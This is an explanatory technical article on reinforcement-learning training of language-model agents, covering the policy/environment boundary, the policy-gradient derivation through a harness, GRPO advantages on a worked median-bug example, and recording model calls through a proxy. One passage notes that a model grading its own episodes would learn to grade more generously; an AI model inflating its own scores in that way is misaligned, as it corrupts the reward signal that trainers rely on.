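# Treating the language model as the policy and its tools, memory and harness as the environment: credit assignment in agent reinforcement learning

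## Background: how a language-model agent runs and how reinforcement learning trains it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a code repository, booking a table through a website or answering a question from a collection of documents. The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools called in its output, stores any memory the agent has and determines when to stop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming.

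In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Many systems that train agents this way treat only the language model as the learner, or policy, and everything else, including the harness, tools and memory, as the environment. Developers can then train an agent without taking its harness apart, but they face the problem of credit assignment. A run may contain a hundred requests to the model and end in a single score, so the trainer has to determine how much each request contributed to that score.

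### One small task from start to finish

Suppose the file `stats.py` in a Python repository has a function that should return the median of a list. The function sorts the list and returns the element at position `len(xs)//2`. It correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 9], but for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 when the median is 2.5. The task is a one-line bug report that the median is wrong for lists of even length.

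The harness builds a prompt from its general instructions, a description of the only available tool (a command line) and the bug report. The model responds with a little reasoning and a command that prints `stats.py`. A prompt and its response together make up a call. The harness runs the command, then builds a second prompt from the first prompt, the first response and the contents of the file. The second response contains a command that rewrites the function to average the two middle elements when the length is even. The command in the third response runs the repository's own tests, which pass. The fourth response says that the work is done and contains no command, so the harness stops. A grader then runs hidden tests, which never appeared in any prompt, and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The complete run is called an episode, though papers also call it a rollout,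 trajectory or session.

Real training tasks are larger but have the same structure. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training coding agents, pairs a problem statement and a prepared repository with a program that checks the result and returns a single 0 or 1. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained on 1,700 tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, and 1,000 of them were change requests on real repositories with hidden tests.

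Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt in the example grows with every call because the harness keeps appending to it, but it cannot exceed the model's context window, the largest number of tokens that one call can hold. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the window has to fit both the input and the output, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use it up. Mehta and colleagues used a window of 262,144 tokens in their experiments.

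### States, observations and actions

The policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and for an agent that rule is the language model. The state is the full situation at a given moment, including the files on disk, the running processes and the harness's own variables. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy, which for an agent is the prompt. It is convenient to count the agent's whole response to one call, including any reasoning text, as one action, although some papers treat each token in the response as a separate action.

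A reward is a number the environment sends back, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards. Many set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), another training framework for agents, typically sets this factor to 1, so later rewards are not shrunk. The median task has one reward, at the end, so without discounting the return is the same from every call.

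Reinforcement-learning theory describes such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The process is partially observable if the policy receives only part of the state, as is usually the case for an agent. During the first call of the example, the faulty line is on the disk, but the prompt contains only a complaint about it.

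### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the model's weights directly. The trainer lets the policy act, looks at what happened, and raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than some reference value. A negative advantage lowers the log-probability. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

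Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of a model with weights $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $A_t$ is the advantage of that action, and the average is over episodes of $T$ calls. For an agent, the prompt serves as $s_t$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single advantage for the response multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability.

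The simplest member of the family, REINFORCE, uses the plain return as $A_t$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this estimate as unbiased but high in variance, meaning that it is correct on average but noisy in any particular batch. With rewards of 0 and 1, failures also have no effect on the update, and every success gets the same weight, however easy the task was. Subtracting a baseline from the return helps with both problems. If the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one and the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average.

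### Group-relative policy optimization

The remaining question is where to get the baseline. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets it from repetition. The trainer runs the same task $G$ times with the same policy, collects the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*) used this formula to train DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model for mathematical and other reasoning. Suppose four episodes of the median task go as follows.

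| Episode | Calls | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | The run described above | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 | The new code averages two elements for every list, which breaks odd lengths; the agent stops without running any tests | 0 | −1 |
| C | 4 | The new code divides with rounding, so [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2; the repository's own tests cover only odd lengths, and pass | 0 | −1 |
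| D | 6 | The agent opens two irrelevant documents, then makes the same fix as in A | 1 | +1 |

The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, −1, −1, +1. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets about ±0.87 instead.)

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much different tasks count. If one episode in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the lone success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore produce advantages of larger magnitude for the exceptional episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a proposal to drop the division for this reason. It also covers the drawback,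 which is that rare successes on hard tasks then count less, even though the model might learn a lot from them.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the policy solves a task with probability $q$, the chance that all rewards are equal is $q^G + (1-q)^G$. For groups of eight, Mehta and colleagues calculate this as 43% at $q = 0.1$ and 66% at $q = 0.05$. They give partial credit so that episodes can still be ranked when none succeeds completely. An episode that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, unless it breaks a test of existing behaviour, in which case it scores 0. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks instead. It ran its starting model four times on each candidate task and removed those the model solved every time, but kept about a thousand that the model never solved,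 so that the set would not be too easy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. It limits how much an update can improve the training objective by moving an action's probability away from its old value, and GRPO keeps this limit. PPO also usually trains a critic, a second learned function that estimates the expected return from each state, so that the baseline can vary within an episode. According to Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, GRPO is the most common choice for agents, though some developers have gone back to PPO for long tasks.

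### One reward, many calls

GRPO became well known for training models on problems that they answer in a single response. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and gave equal weight to rewards for a correct final answer and for a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Credit assignment is crude even here, because a mistaken step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it. But each response is one continuous piece of text from one model, and it is always clear which response earned the reward.

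The outcome of an agent's episode depends on a chain of responses with tool results in between. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing repositories, Mehta and colleagues' starting model took a median of 150 steps, and their trained version took 98. A group of eight episodes with 100 calls each has 800 responses to grade, but a pass-or-fail reward provides only eight values, each a one or a zero.

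In the median task, printing `stats.py` was as sensible in episode C as in episode A. But if the trainer gives every call the advantage of its episode, it discourages printing the file in C and encourages it in A. The two pointless document lookups in D get the same +1 advantage as the fix. Longer episodes make this worse. Zhang points out that one bad tool call at turn 3 can lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it.

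Outcome rewards are a crude signal, but they do train agents. He et al. trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on about 6,000 small repair tasks using a GRPO objective and outcome rewards. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, from 41.8% to 56.4%.

### How agent training got here

Zhang divides the history into three overlapping phases. In 2022 and 2023, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to fit single responses of around 500 tokens to human preferences. From 2023 to 2025, they focused on reasoning, with much longer responses and rewards for correct answers. Serious work on agents began in 2024. Developers were slow to extend reinforcement learning to coding. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long.

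The first software for training agents kept an assumption from single-response training. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption as treating episode generation as a Python function that the trainer controlled. Anyone who wanted to train an agent had to write its loop inside the training framework. The trainer then joined all the turns into one long sequence of tokens and masked the tokens the model had not written. For episode A, the sequence would hold the instructions, the first response, the contents of `stats.py`, the second response and so on, and only the four responses would count in the update.

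This works well for a loop that only appends to its history. A product such as Claude Code or Codex is harder to handle this way because it may start subagents or replace old parts of the history with a summary, leaving no single growing sequence to mask. Researchers often built a simplified harness for training instead, but Yu and colleagues object that the deployed agent is then not the one that was trained.

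In August 2025, Luo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced *Agent Lightning*, which kept the agent running as its own program outside the trainer. The agent sent its requests to an address served by the model in training. Each call became a separate record of input, output and reward, and the trainer did not need to know how the agent had composed the input. The group tested the method on three existing agents, which wrote database queries, answered questions from retrieved documents and did arithmetic with a calculator. Rewards rose steadily on all three, even though the method gave every call in an episode the same final return. None of the tasks was long by the standards of a coding agent.

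In 2026, others applied the idea to full-sized harnesses. Xu and colleagues published Polar in May and trained models through harnesses including Codex and Claude Code by recording the traffic between harness and model. OpenForgeRL followed in July with agents that operate browsers and desktops, and LEGO-RL followed in August. According to He and colleagues, established frameworks that had required the loop to run inside the trainer, including verl, AReaL and slime, added the same kind of recording. Du and colleagues state the underlying design choice, which is to treat the harness as part of the environment and optimize only the policy that the harness calls.

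## Drawing the boundary at the model's input and output

Reinforcement-learning theory does not fix where the line between policy and environment goes. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that a pre-processing step in the same problem can be placed on either side of the line. The choice changes basic quantities such as the value function, which gives the expected return from each state. In a language-model agent, the harness is a very large pre-processing step. Agent Lightning and the systems that followed it put the whole harness in the environment, so only prompts and responses cross the boundary.

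### The decision process

Luo and colleagues define the state as a snapshot of the running agent program, the observation as one prompt and the action as one whole response. Their example is an agent that answers questions from documents, with four main variables: the user's question, a search query, the retrieved passages and the answer. In the first call, the model receives the question and writes the query. A search tool then fetches passages, and in the second call the model receives the question and the passages and writes the answer. The snapshot covers all four variables, but the first prompt contains only the question.

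A full record of such a run would be a graph showing what each component passed to the others. Luo and colleagues found that this graph was difficult to reconstruct from execution logs, and that training did not need it because the records of the model's own calls were enough.

In the 2026 version, He and colleagues split the hidden state into two parts:

$$s_t = (h_t, e_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the harness's state, such as its list of messages, and $e_t$ is the state of the outside world, such as the files on disk. The harness builds a set of messages from $h_t$, a template joins them into one text, and a tokenizer converts the text into the exact token sequence $p_t$ that the model receives. The model samples a response $a_t$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t)$. The trainer records the pair $(p_t, a_t)$ and observes neither $h_t$ nor $e_t$ directly.

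This definition assumes no relation between one prompt and the next, so it covers a harness that only appends to its history as well as one that rewrites it or hands part of the work to a subagent. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, draws the boundary in the same place and says a single action may contain reasoning, a tool request, an operation on the context, a message to a subagent, or any mixture of these.

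Yu and colleagues use slightly different notation in OpenForgeRL, writing $\mathcal{H}(s_t)$ for the prompt that the harness makes from what the environment returns. They call $s_t$ a state, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is technically an observation. They define an episode as an unordered collection of pairs $(\mathcal{H}(s_t), a_t)$. The gradient calculation shows why discarding the order does no harm when every pair carries the same return.

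### Why the trainer can ignore the harness

Let $\tau$ stand for everything that happens in an episode, including the parts that the trainer never observes. Its probability is a product of four kinds of term, after a starting term $\mu$ for the initial state:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \mu(h_1, e_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{K(p_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{prompt building}} \; \underbrace{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid p_t)}_{\text{model}} \; \underbrace{W(o_t, e_{t+1} \mid h_t, e_t, a_t)}_{\text{tools and outside world}} \; \underbrace{U(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, o_t)}_{\text{harness update}}$$

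The symbol $o_t$ stands for whatever comes back from the tools. The harness update includes the decision to stop or continue.

Training aims to raise the expected return $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Because the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, one can replace $\nabla P_\theta$ with $P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

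The logarithm turns the product into a sum of $\log \mu$, $\log K$, $\log \pi_\theta$, $\log W$ and $\log U$ terms. Only the $\pi_\theta$ terms contain the weights $\theta$, so the gradients of all the others are zero. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid p_t)\right]$$

The harness still has a large influence on the result because it affects which prompts occur and what return follows from a response. The trainer accounts for that influence by running the harness and collecting samples. It never has to evaluate $K$, $W$ or $U$, and it doesn't even need the number of variables in the harness. This is why, according to Xu and colleagues, the recording software in Polar can work without any information about how the harness handles planning, tool management and stopping.

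A small calculation illustrates the cancellation. Suppose that just before finishing, the model runs the tests with probability $q$ and otherwise stops. The harness passes on the test output 80% of the time and loses it the other 20%. Episodes succeed 90% of the time if the output arrives and 50% of the time if it does not. Running the tests therefore leads to success with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for stopping. If the reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return is $0.82q + 0.5(1-q)$, which rises by 0.32 per unit of $q$. The policy-gradient estimate is $R/q$ after an episode in which the model ran the tests and $-R/(1-q)$ after one in which it stopped. Its average is $q \cdot 0.82/q - (1-q) \cdot 0.5/(1-q)$, which is also 0.32. The trainer computes each estimate from $q$, the model's choice and the reward, without using the harness's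 80% delivery rate.

The mathematics is older than language-model agents. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace the logarithm trick to work on simulation in the 1960s. They also show that if the next state depends on the weights only through the chosen action, the policy's terms can replace the unknown transition probabilities, and the learner doesn't need to know the underlying state. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved the result for episodes with a single reward at the end. With a constant learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward.

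The remaining expression is a sum over calls, so each pair contributes separately. For episode A of the median task, the trainer can treat the four pairs as four prompt-response examples, each with weight 1, and add the results in any order. An algorithm written for single responses can do this unchanged, which is one reason the approach appealed to Luo and colleagues. But all four returns come from one run of the hidden tests, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

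Luo and colleagues also point out that a developer can choose which calls to train on. In their question-answering agent, one could train only on the calls that write search queries. In the derivation, this treats the answering calls as if a frozen model had made them, which is only approximately right when both roles share weights, because the update that improves the queries also changes the answers.

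The theorem guarantees only that updates are right on average, not that training will be fast or reach the best policy. Williams found the episodic version of the algorithm especially slow, which he attributed to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past time steps. He expected such algorithms to settle mostly at local maxima, with a small chance of getting stuck somewhere worse. Modern trainers also subtract baselines, which need not change the average update, and apply clipping and other adjustments that do change it.

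### When the derivation fails

The argument requires $\theta$ to appear only in the recorded model terms. Real harnesses can violate this without anyone noticing. Suppose a harness uses the model being trained to summarize the history, but sends the request to an address that the trainer does not record. The prompt-building term $K$ then depends on $\theta$, and the trainer's sum omits the gradient of $\log K$. Recording the call fixes the problem because the summary becomes another model response with its own prompt. Summarizing with a frozen model also fixes it because $K$ no longer depends on $\theta$.

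The same applies to the reward. Baxter and Bartlett note that if the reward itself depends on the weights, the gradient gains an extra term:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau) + R_\theta(\tau) \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

This would happen if the model in training graded its own episodes. A developer would probably not want to include the missing term then, because it would train the model to grade more generously. Recording the grading calls as ordinary actions would also train it to grade more generously, and using a frozen grader avoids both problems.

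When an episode contains several calls with an identical prompt, He and colleagues keep only the last, because they treat the earlier ones as retries or as otherwise superseded. This is harmless if the earlier calls failed because of a dropped connection, which has nothing to do with what the model wrote. It is less safe if the harness rejects malformed responses and repeats the call, because which responses are kept then depends on $\theta$, and the sum omits the terms for the rejected ones.

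Files and notes from earlier episodes do not cause this error because, although earlier versions of the model wrote them, they do not depend on the current weights. The gradient does leave out any benefit that notes written now might have for later episodes.

The derivation also requires the trainer to score each response under the prompt that produced it. The term in the sum is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid p_t)$, with the exact $p_t$ that the model received. He and colleagues warn that some ways of joining calls into longer training samples replace it with a slightly different prompt $\tilde{p}_t$. To see what goes wrong, imagine that every response earns the same reward, so that there is nothing to learn. Under the true prompt the average update is zero, because

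$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid p_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid p_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid p_t) = 0$$

If $\tilde{p}_t$ replaces $p_t$ inside the logarithm, the terms no longer cancel. With a positive reward, the trainer then pushes the model to respond to $\tilde{p}_t$ as it responded to $p_t$, whether or not that response suits $\tilde{p}_t$. The error may be tiny if the prompts differ only in how the tokenizer split a word, but it could be serious if one lacks a tool result.

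### What the prompt leaves out

The derivation doesn't require the prompt to contain everything relevant. But the policy can act only on the prompt, so it responds the same way to any two situations that produce the same prompt.

How much this limits the model depends on the harness. If the prompt contains every response and tool result so far, the model has all the information the agent has received, and it can often look up what is missing, as it did when it printed `stats.py` in the median task. Problems arise when the harness drops from the prompt something the model saw earlier.

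Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1995), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, studied a learner that receives messages about a hidden state and chooses its actions from the current message alone. They showed that a random policy can do considerably better than any deterministic one. For example, suppose a harness shows the model only the latest tool output, and a bug needs fix A in half of all cases and fix B in the other half. After a failed attempt, the prompt contains only the message that the tests fail. A deterministic policy that tries A will keep trying A, so it solves half the tasks. A policy that picks at random each time solves 99.9% of them within ten attempts. With no limit on attempts, it needs two on average, while a policy that remembered what it had tried would need 1.5. Training can find the random policy, but it cannot bring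 the average down to 1.5 without a change to the prompt. Jaakkola and colleagues proved only that their method reaches a local maximum.

Hidden information does more damage to value estimates. For Jaakkola and colleagues, the value of a message $m$ is an average over the states that could lie behind it:

$$V(m) = \sum_s P(s \mid m)\, V(s)$$

Suppose a harness removes each command from the history once it has run and keeps only the output. One command backs up a directory the agent will need, and another deletes that directory. Neither prints anything, so the next prompt is the same in both cases. If episodes succeed 90% of the time after the first command and 10% of the time after the second, and the model uses them equally often, a perfectly trained critic assigns that prompt a value of 0.5. Scoring each command by the value of the next prompt therefore gives both the same score, whereas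 scoring them by the final return gives scores that differ by 0.8 on average.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling point out in *Learning Policies with External Memory* that the mix of hidden states behind an observation usually depends on the policy, so a value estimate can go out of date whenever the policy changes. They note that Q-learning, a standard method that updates each value estimate from the next one, can fail to converge on very simple problems of this kind. Methods that use the total reward received don't assume any relation between successive values. That is a good argument for using whole-episode returns, crude as they are, when the trainer doesn't know what the harness has hidden. A critic that reads only the prompt is still safe as a baseline, because its estimate does not depend on the response that follows.

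Peshkin and colleagues also tested a remedy. They placed a memory outside the policy, included its contents in the policy's input, and gave the policy actions that set and clear its bits. In one of their problems, a cart must travel to a loading point and back, but it cannot observe whether it is loaded, and the right direction depends on that hidden bit. With enough bits of external memory, the best such policy makes the whole agent behave optimally, even though the policy itself retains nothing between steps. A coding agent that writes notes to a file and later reads them back works the same way. Putting memory in the environment therefore need not limit what the agent can do, provided that the policy learns to store the right information.

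### Other places to draw the line

Researchers have drawn the boundary in several other places, usually because they wanted to train or study something that the call-level view holds fixed.

| What the trainer changes | What belongs to the environment | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with a whole response as the action | Harness, tools, memory and outside world | An existing agent that has to run as it is |
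| The model, with each token as an action | Whatever adds tokens that the model did not write | Locating a mistake inside a long response |
| The model, which also predicts tool results | The real tools and outside world, when the agent uses them | Trying out actions before taking them |
| A memory, prompt or harness around a frozen model | The frozen model, tools and outside world | No access to the model's weights |
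| Model and harness together | Tools and outside world | One developer controls both |

**Every token as an action.** Yang and colleagues describe the usual token-level view of a single response. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token, so all the randomness is in the policy. This view and the call-level view give the same policy gradient if every token in a response gets the same advantage. The gradients differ when the trainer weights tokens differently, for instance because a critic's estimate of success drops sharply halfway through a long piece of reasoning. Luo and colleagues combine the two views by assigning credit to calls first and then to the tokens within each call.

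Token-level formulations normally express tool use in tokens too. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) proposes letting the model choose either a token or an action that belongs directly to an external environment. The policy then does some of the work a harness does when it parses tool requests from text.

**Predicted tool results.** *EnvACE* (2026) enlarges the policy in another way. After writing an action, the model also writes the response it expects from the environment and bases its next decision on that prediction. In the notation above, a model term that depends on $\theta$ replaces $W$, so the gradient must include the predicted observations. At test time, the agent can rehearse several candidate actions and carry out only the most promising one. Rehearsal is attractive when real actions are slow or hard to undo, but its value depends on how accurate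 the model's predictions are.

**A learned memory or harness around a frozen model.** Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, leave the language model's weights untouched and train the component that retrieves past cases for it. If $M$ is the store of cases and $c$ is one case, the behaviour of the whole agent is

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

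The trainer adjusts only the retrieval policy $\mu$, so the action that learning improves is now the choice of a case. In Zhou and colleagues' formula for the probability of an episode, the language model's term is a fixed factor, as the harness terms are in Agent Lightning.

This improved an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 without updating either model. On the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and web research, the agent found the right answer within three tries for 87.88% of questions. On types of questions unlike those that produced its stored cases, the case memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points. The frozen model limits the method, because a retrieved case can only help with tasks the model can do once it has seen an example.

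Others keep the model frozen and change the harness code. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark from changing only the harness around a fixed model. Its own method gives a coding agent a directory with the source code, execution traces and scores of all earlier harnesses, and has the agent propose a new harness. This search uses no policy gradient and produces a single harness for all tasks. *Turbo Harness* (2026) adds a small editor model that patches the harness for each task, and trains the editor by reinforcement learning. The editor is the policy, and the large model that carries out the task is part of its environment. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can optimize harnesses and finds that newer releases generally do better.

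Users get a model and its harness as one product, so it is natural to think of both as the agent. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this to explain agents' behaviour. It divides an agent's policy into a language model and a scaffold (another word for harness), and treats the tools as part of the environment. Holding the tools constant lets evaluators attribute differences between agents to the model or the scaffold. This boundary suits evaluators better because they want to know what the complete agent will do and which part is responsible.

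*CoHARL* (2026) writes the training goal as $\max_{\theta, h} J(\theta, h)$, where $h$ is now the harness's code. This is hard to optimize because ordinary code has no weights to differentiate. *Co-Harness* (2026) adds that testing a harness takes complete runs of the agent, that rewards are sparse, and that a change in the model affects which harness edits are worth making. It therefore alternates between improving the harness with the model fixed and improving the model with the harness fixed. CoHARL trains the model across a pool of harnesses and also keeps their code fixed during each update. In both cases, the step that trains the model still treats the harness as part of the environment.

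Combining harness changes with reinforcement learning of the model can work better than changing the harness alone. *HarnessX* (2026) compared the two approaches using a model with 9 billion parameters. The combination raised the best success rate from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

*JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models, an Engineer that writes a harness program and a Solver that carries out the task under it. Both are rewarded according to whether the task succeeds. Each model learns from its own tokens, and no gradient passes through the program. The derivation covers this case because the Engineer's program is one more response in the product, with its own prompt and weights, and executing the program is part of the environment. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the pair succeeded 97.0% of the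 time. Training only the Solver, with no learned harness, gave 89.5%, and training only the Engineer gave 80.5%. Training the Solver with harnesses written by an untrained Engineer gave 90.5%, so most of the gain over Solver-only training came from training the Engineer as well.

Wu and colleagues also trained the Solver and the Engineer in long alternating phases, which worked badly. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell at each stage, to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find out why, they tested one saved harness with an earlier and a later version of the Solver. The later version did 47.5 points worse. Without the harness, it still did 34.5 points worse, so the Solver itself had deteriorated. The other 13 points came from the harness harming the later Solver more than the earlier one.

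In one failure, the task was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness tracked progress but looked up the last action under the wrong dictionary key, so it did not register that the sponge was already clean and kept directing the Solver to find and clean it. The earlier Solver completed the task anyway. The later Solver finished in 14 turns without the harness but reached the 50-turn limit with it.

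## Recording the calls and building training samples

To compute the policy gradient, the trainer needs the exact tokens of every prompt and response, and the episode's return. A harness supplies none of these, since it just sends text to a model's network address and gets text back. Developers therefore put a proxy server between the harness and the model and record the traffic there.

### From the harness to the log

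Most harnesses let the user set the model's address in a configuration file or an environment variable, so the user can point a harness at a proxy without changing its code. In Agent Lightning v1.0, He and colleagues include each episode's identifier in the address, so they can sort the calls by episode without any help from the agent.

According to Xu and colleagues, Polar's proxy first identifies which company's format the harness is using, then converts the request to a common format and adds a setting that makes the model server return log-probabilities. It forwards the request and stores the prompt tokens, the sampled tokens and their log-probabilities. It then converts the response back to the harness's format. If the harness requests a streamed response, the proxy waits for the whole text and then sends it piece by piece.

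The trainer needs the log-probabilities because PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. The token numbers used to be harder to get because the interfaces that agents normally use returned only text, which trainers had to tokenize again. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM, a program for running language models, has had an option to return the token numbers of the prompt and response alongside the text. Its developers described the option in *No More Retokenization Drift* (October 2025).

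For episode A of the median task, the log contains four call records and, once the hidden tests have run, a fifth record with the reward of 1. All five share an identifier. The trainer turns the calls into training samples, which normally all receive the episode's reward. He and colleagues put all the samples from one episode into the same update, because otherwise different versions of the model would process different parts of the episode.

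### Same text, different tokens

In episode A, the second prompt contains the full text of the first call. The harness has the first response only as text, so the server has to turn it back into tokens. This step, called retokenization, can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated.

One cause is that a tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, while a model can generate any sequence of tokens that spells it. In He and colleagues' example, the model writes "having" as `h` and `aving`, and the tokenizer later splits the word into `hav` and `ing`. Agent Lightning's *Adopting the Trajectory Level Aggregation for Faster Training* (2025) describes a more awkward case, in which a response ends with an exclamation mark, the next text starts with two line breaks, and the tokenizer may combine all three characters into one token. The trainer should count the exclamation mark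 as the model's work and ignore the line breaks, but it cannot do both with a single token.

Chat templates, which join a list of messages into one prompt and mark who wrote each one, can also change the text. According to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes the training framework Miles, the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete any model reasoning that came before the latest user message. Some harnesses, such as Terminus-2, label terminal output as a user message, so with these templates, each command the agent runs causes earlier reasoning to be deleted from the next prompt.

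The server also parses the text of each tool call into a structured object, which the template later converts back to text. In LMSYS's example, the model writes a command in compact JSON, a common data format, and the template puts a space after every comma and colon. According to vLLM, the parser may also repair invalid JSON. If the trainer works from the repaired text, the model's mistake is missing from the data, so training cannot correct it.

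Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often retokenization changes the tokens when the text stays the same. They sampled about 2,000 responses from each of four models in three settings. The highest rate was 5.2% of responses, for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school mathematics problems. The rate never exceeded 0.4% for the other three models. In every setting, at most 0.08% of all tokens changed. Dong and Qin also constructed a handful of cases to test templates and tool calls, and in these the text itself often changed. Reapplying a template preserved the text in two of six cases, and writing out a tool call again preserved it in none of nine.

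Even a low failure rate can split many long episodes. An episode of 50 calls has 49 joins between consecutive calls, so if 2% of joins fail, only about 37% of episodes remain unsplit. The result was similar in coding runs by He and colleagues, where on average 36% of episodes remained a single training sample and an episode produced 2.41 samples. Subagents and summaries also split episodes, so these averages do not measure retokenization alone.

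### Training a response under a prompt the model never received

Suppose the trainer joins the first two calls and uses the tokens that the model originally sampled for the first response. He and colleagues compare the prompt the model received, $p_2$, with the stitched prompt the trainer uses, $\tilde{p}_2$:

$$p_2 = p_1 \,\|\, \hat{a}_1 \,\|\, u_1, \qquad \tilde{p}_2 = p_1 \,\|\, a_1 \,\|\, u_1$$

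Here $\|$ joins two sequences, $a_1$ is the sampled response, $\hat{a}_1$ is its copy in the next prompt, and $u_1$ is the tool result with the template's text around it. The model generated $a_2$ from $p_2$, but the trainer scores it after $\tilde{p}_2$, which biases the gradient as described earlier.

The mismatch also interferes with the limit that PPO and GRPO place on updates. Suppose a token in $a_2$ had a probability of 0.5 under $p_2$ but has a probability of 0.3 under $\tilde{p}_2$. Before any training, the ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.6, as if the model had already become much less likely to write the token. With common limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on this ratio, the trainer ignores the token if its advantage is negative, and gives it only 0.6 times the weight it should have if its advantage is positive. Some trainers recompute the older probability using the same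 stitched prompt. The ratio then starts at 1, which hides the mismatch, but the gradient is still computed on the wrong prompt.

A trainer that tokenizes the stored text again makes a related error, because it may score response tokens that the model did not sample. Importance sampling can correct for data from an older version of the model by reweighting each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the current and older versions. Dong and Qin point out that this does not apply directly here, because the tokens used in training no longer match the ones generated.

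Dong and Qin tested how much this second error matters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition and split about one token in 25 into two, leaving the text unchanged. This shifted the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of eight responses did. Splits near the start of a response shifted it 1.65 times as far as splits near the end. The shifts pointed partly in the same direction across batches, so they would not entirely average out.

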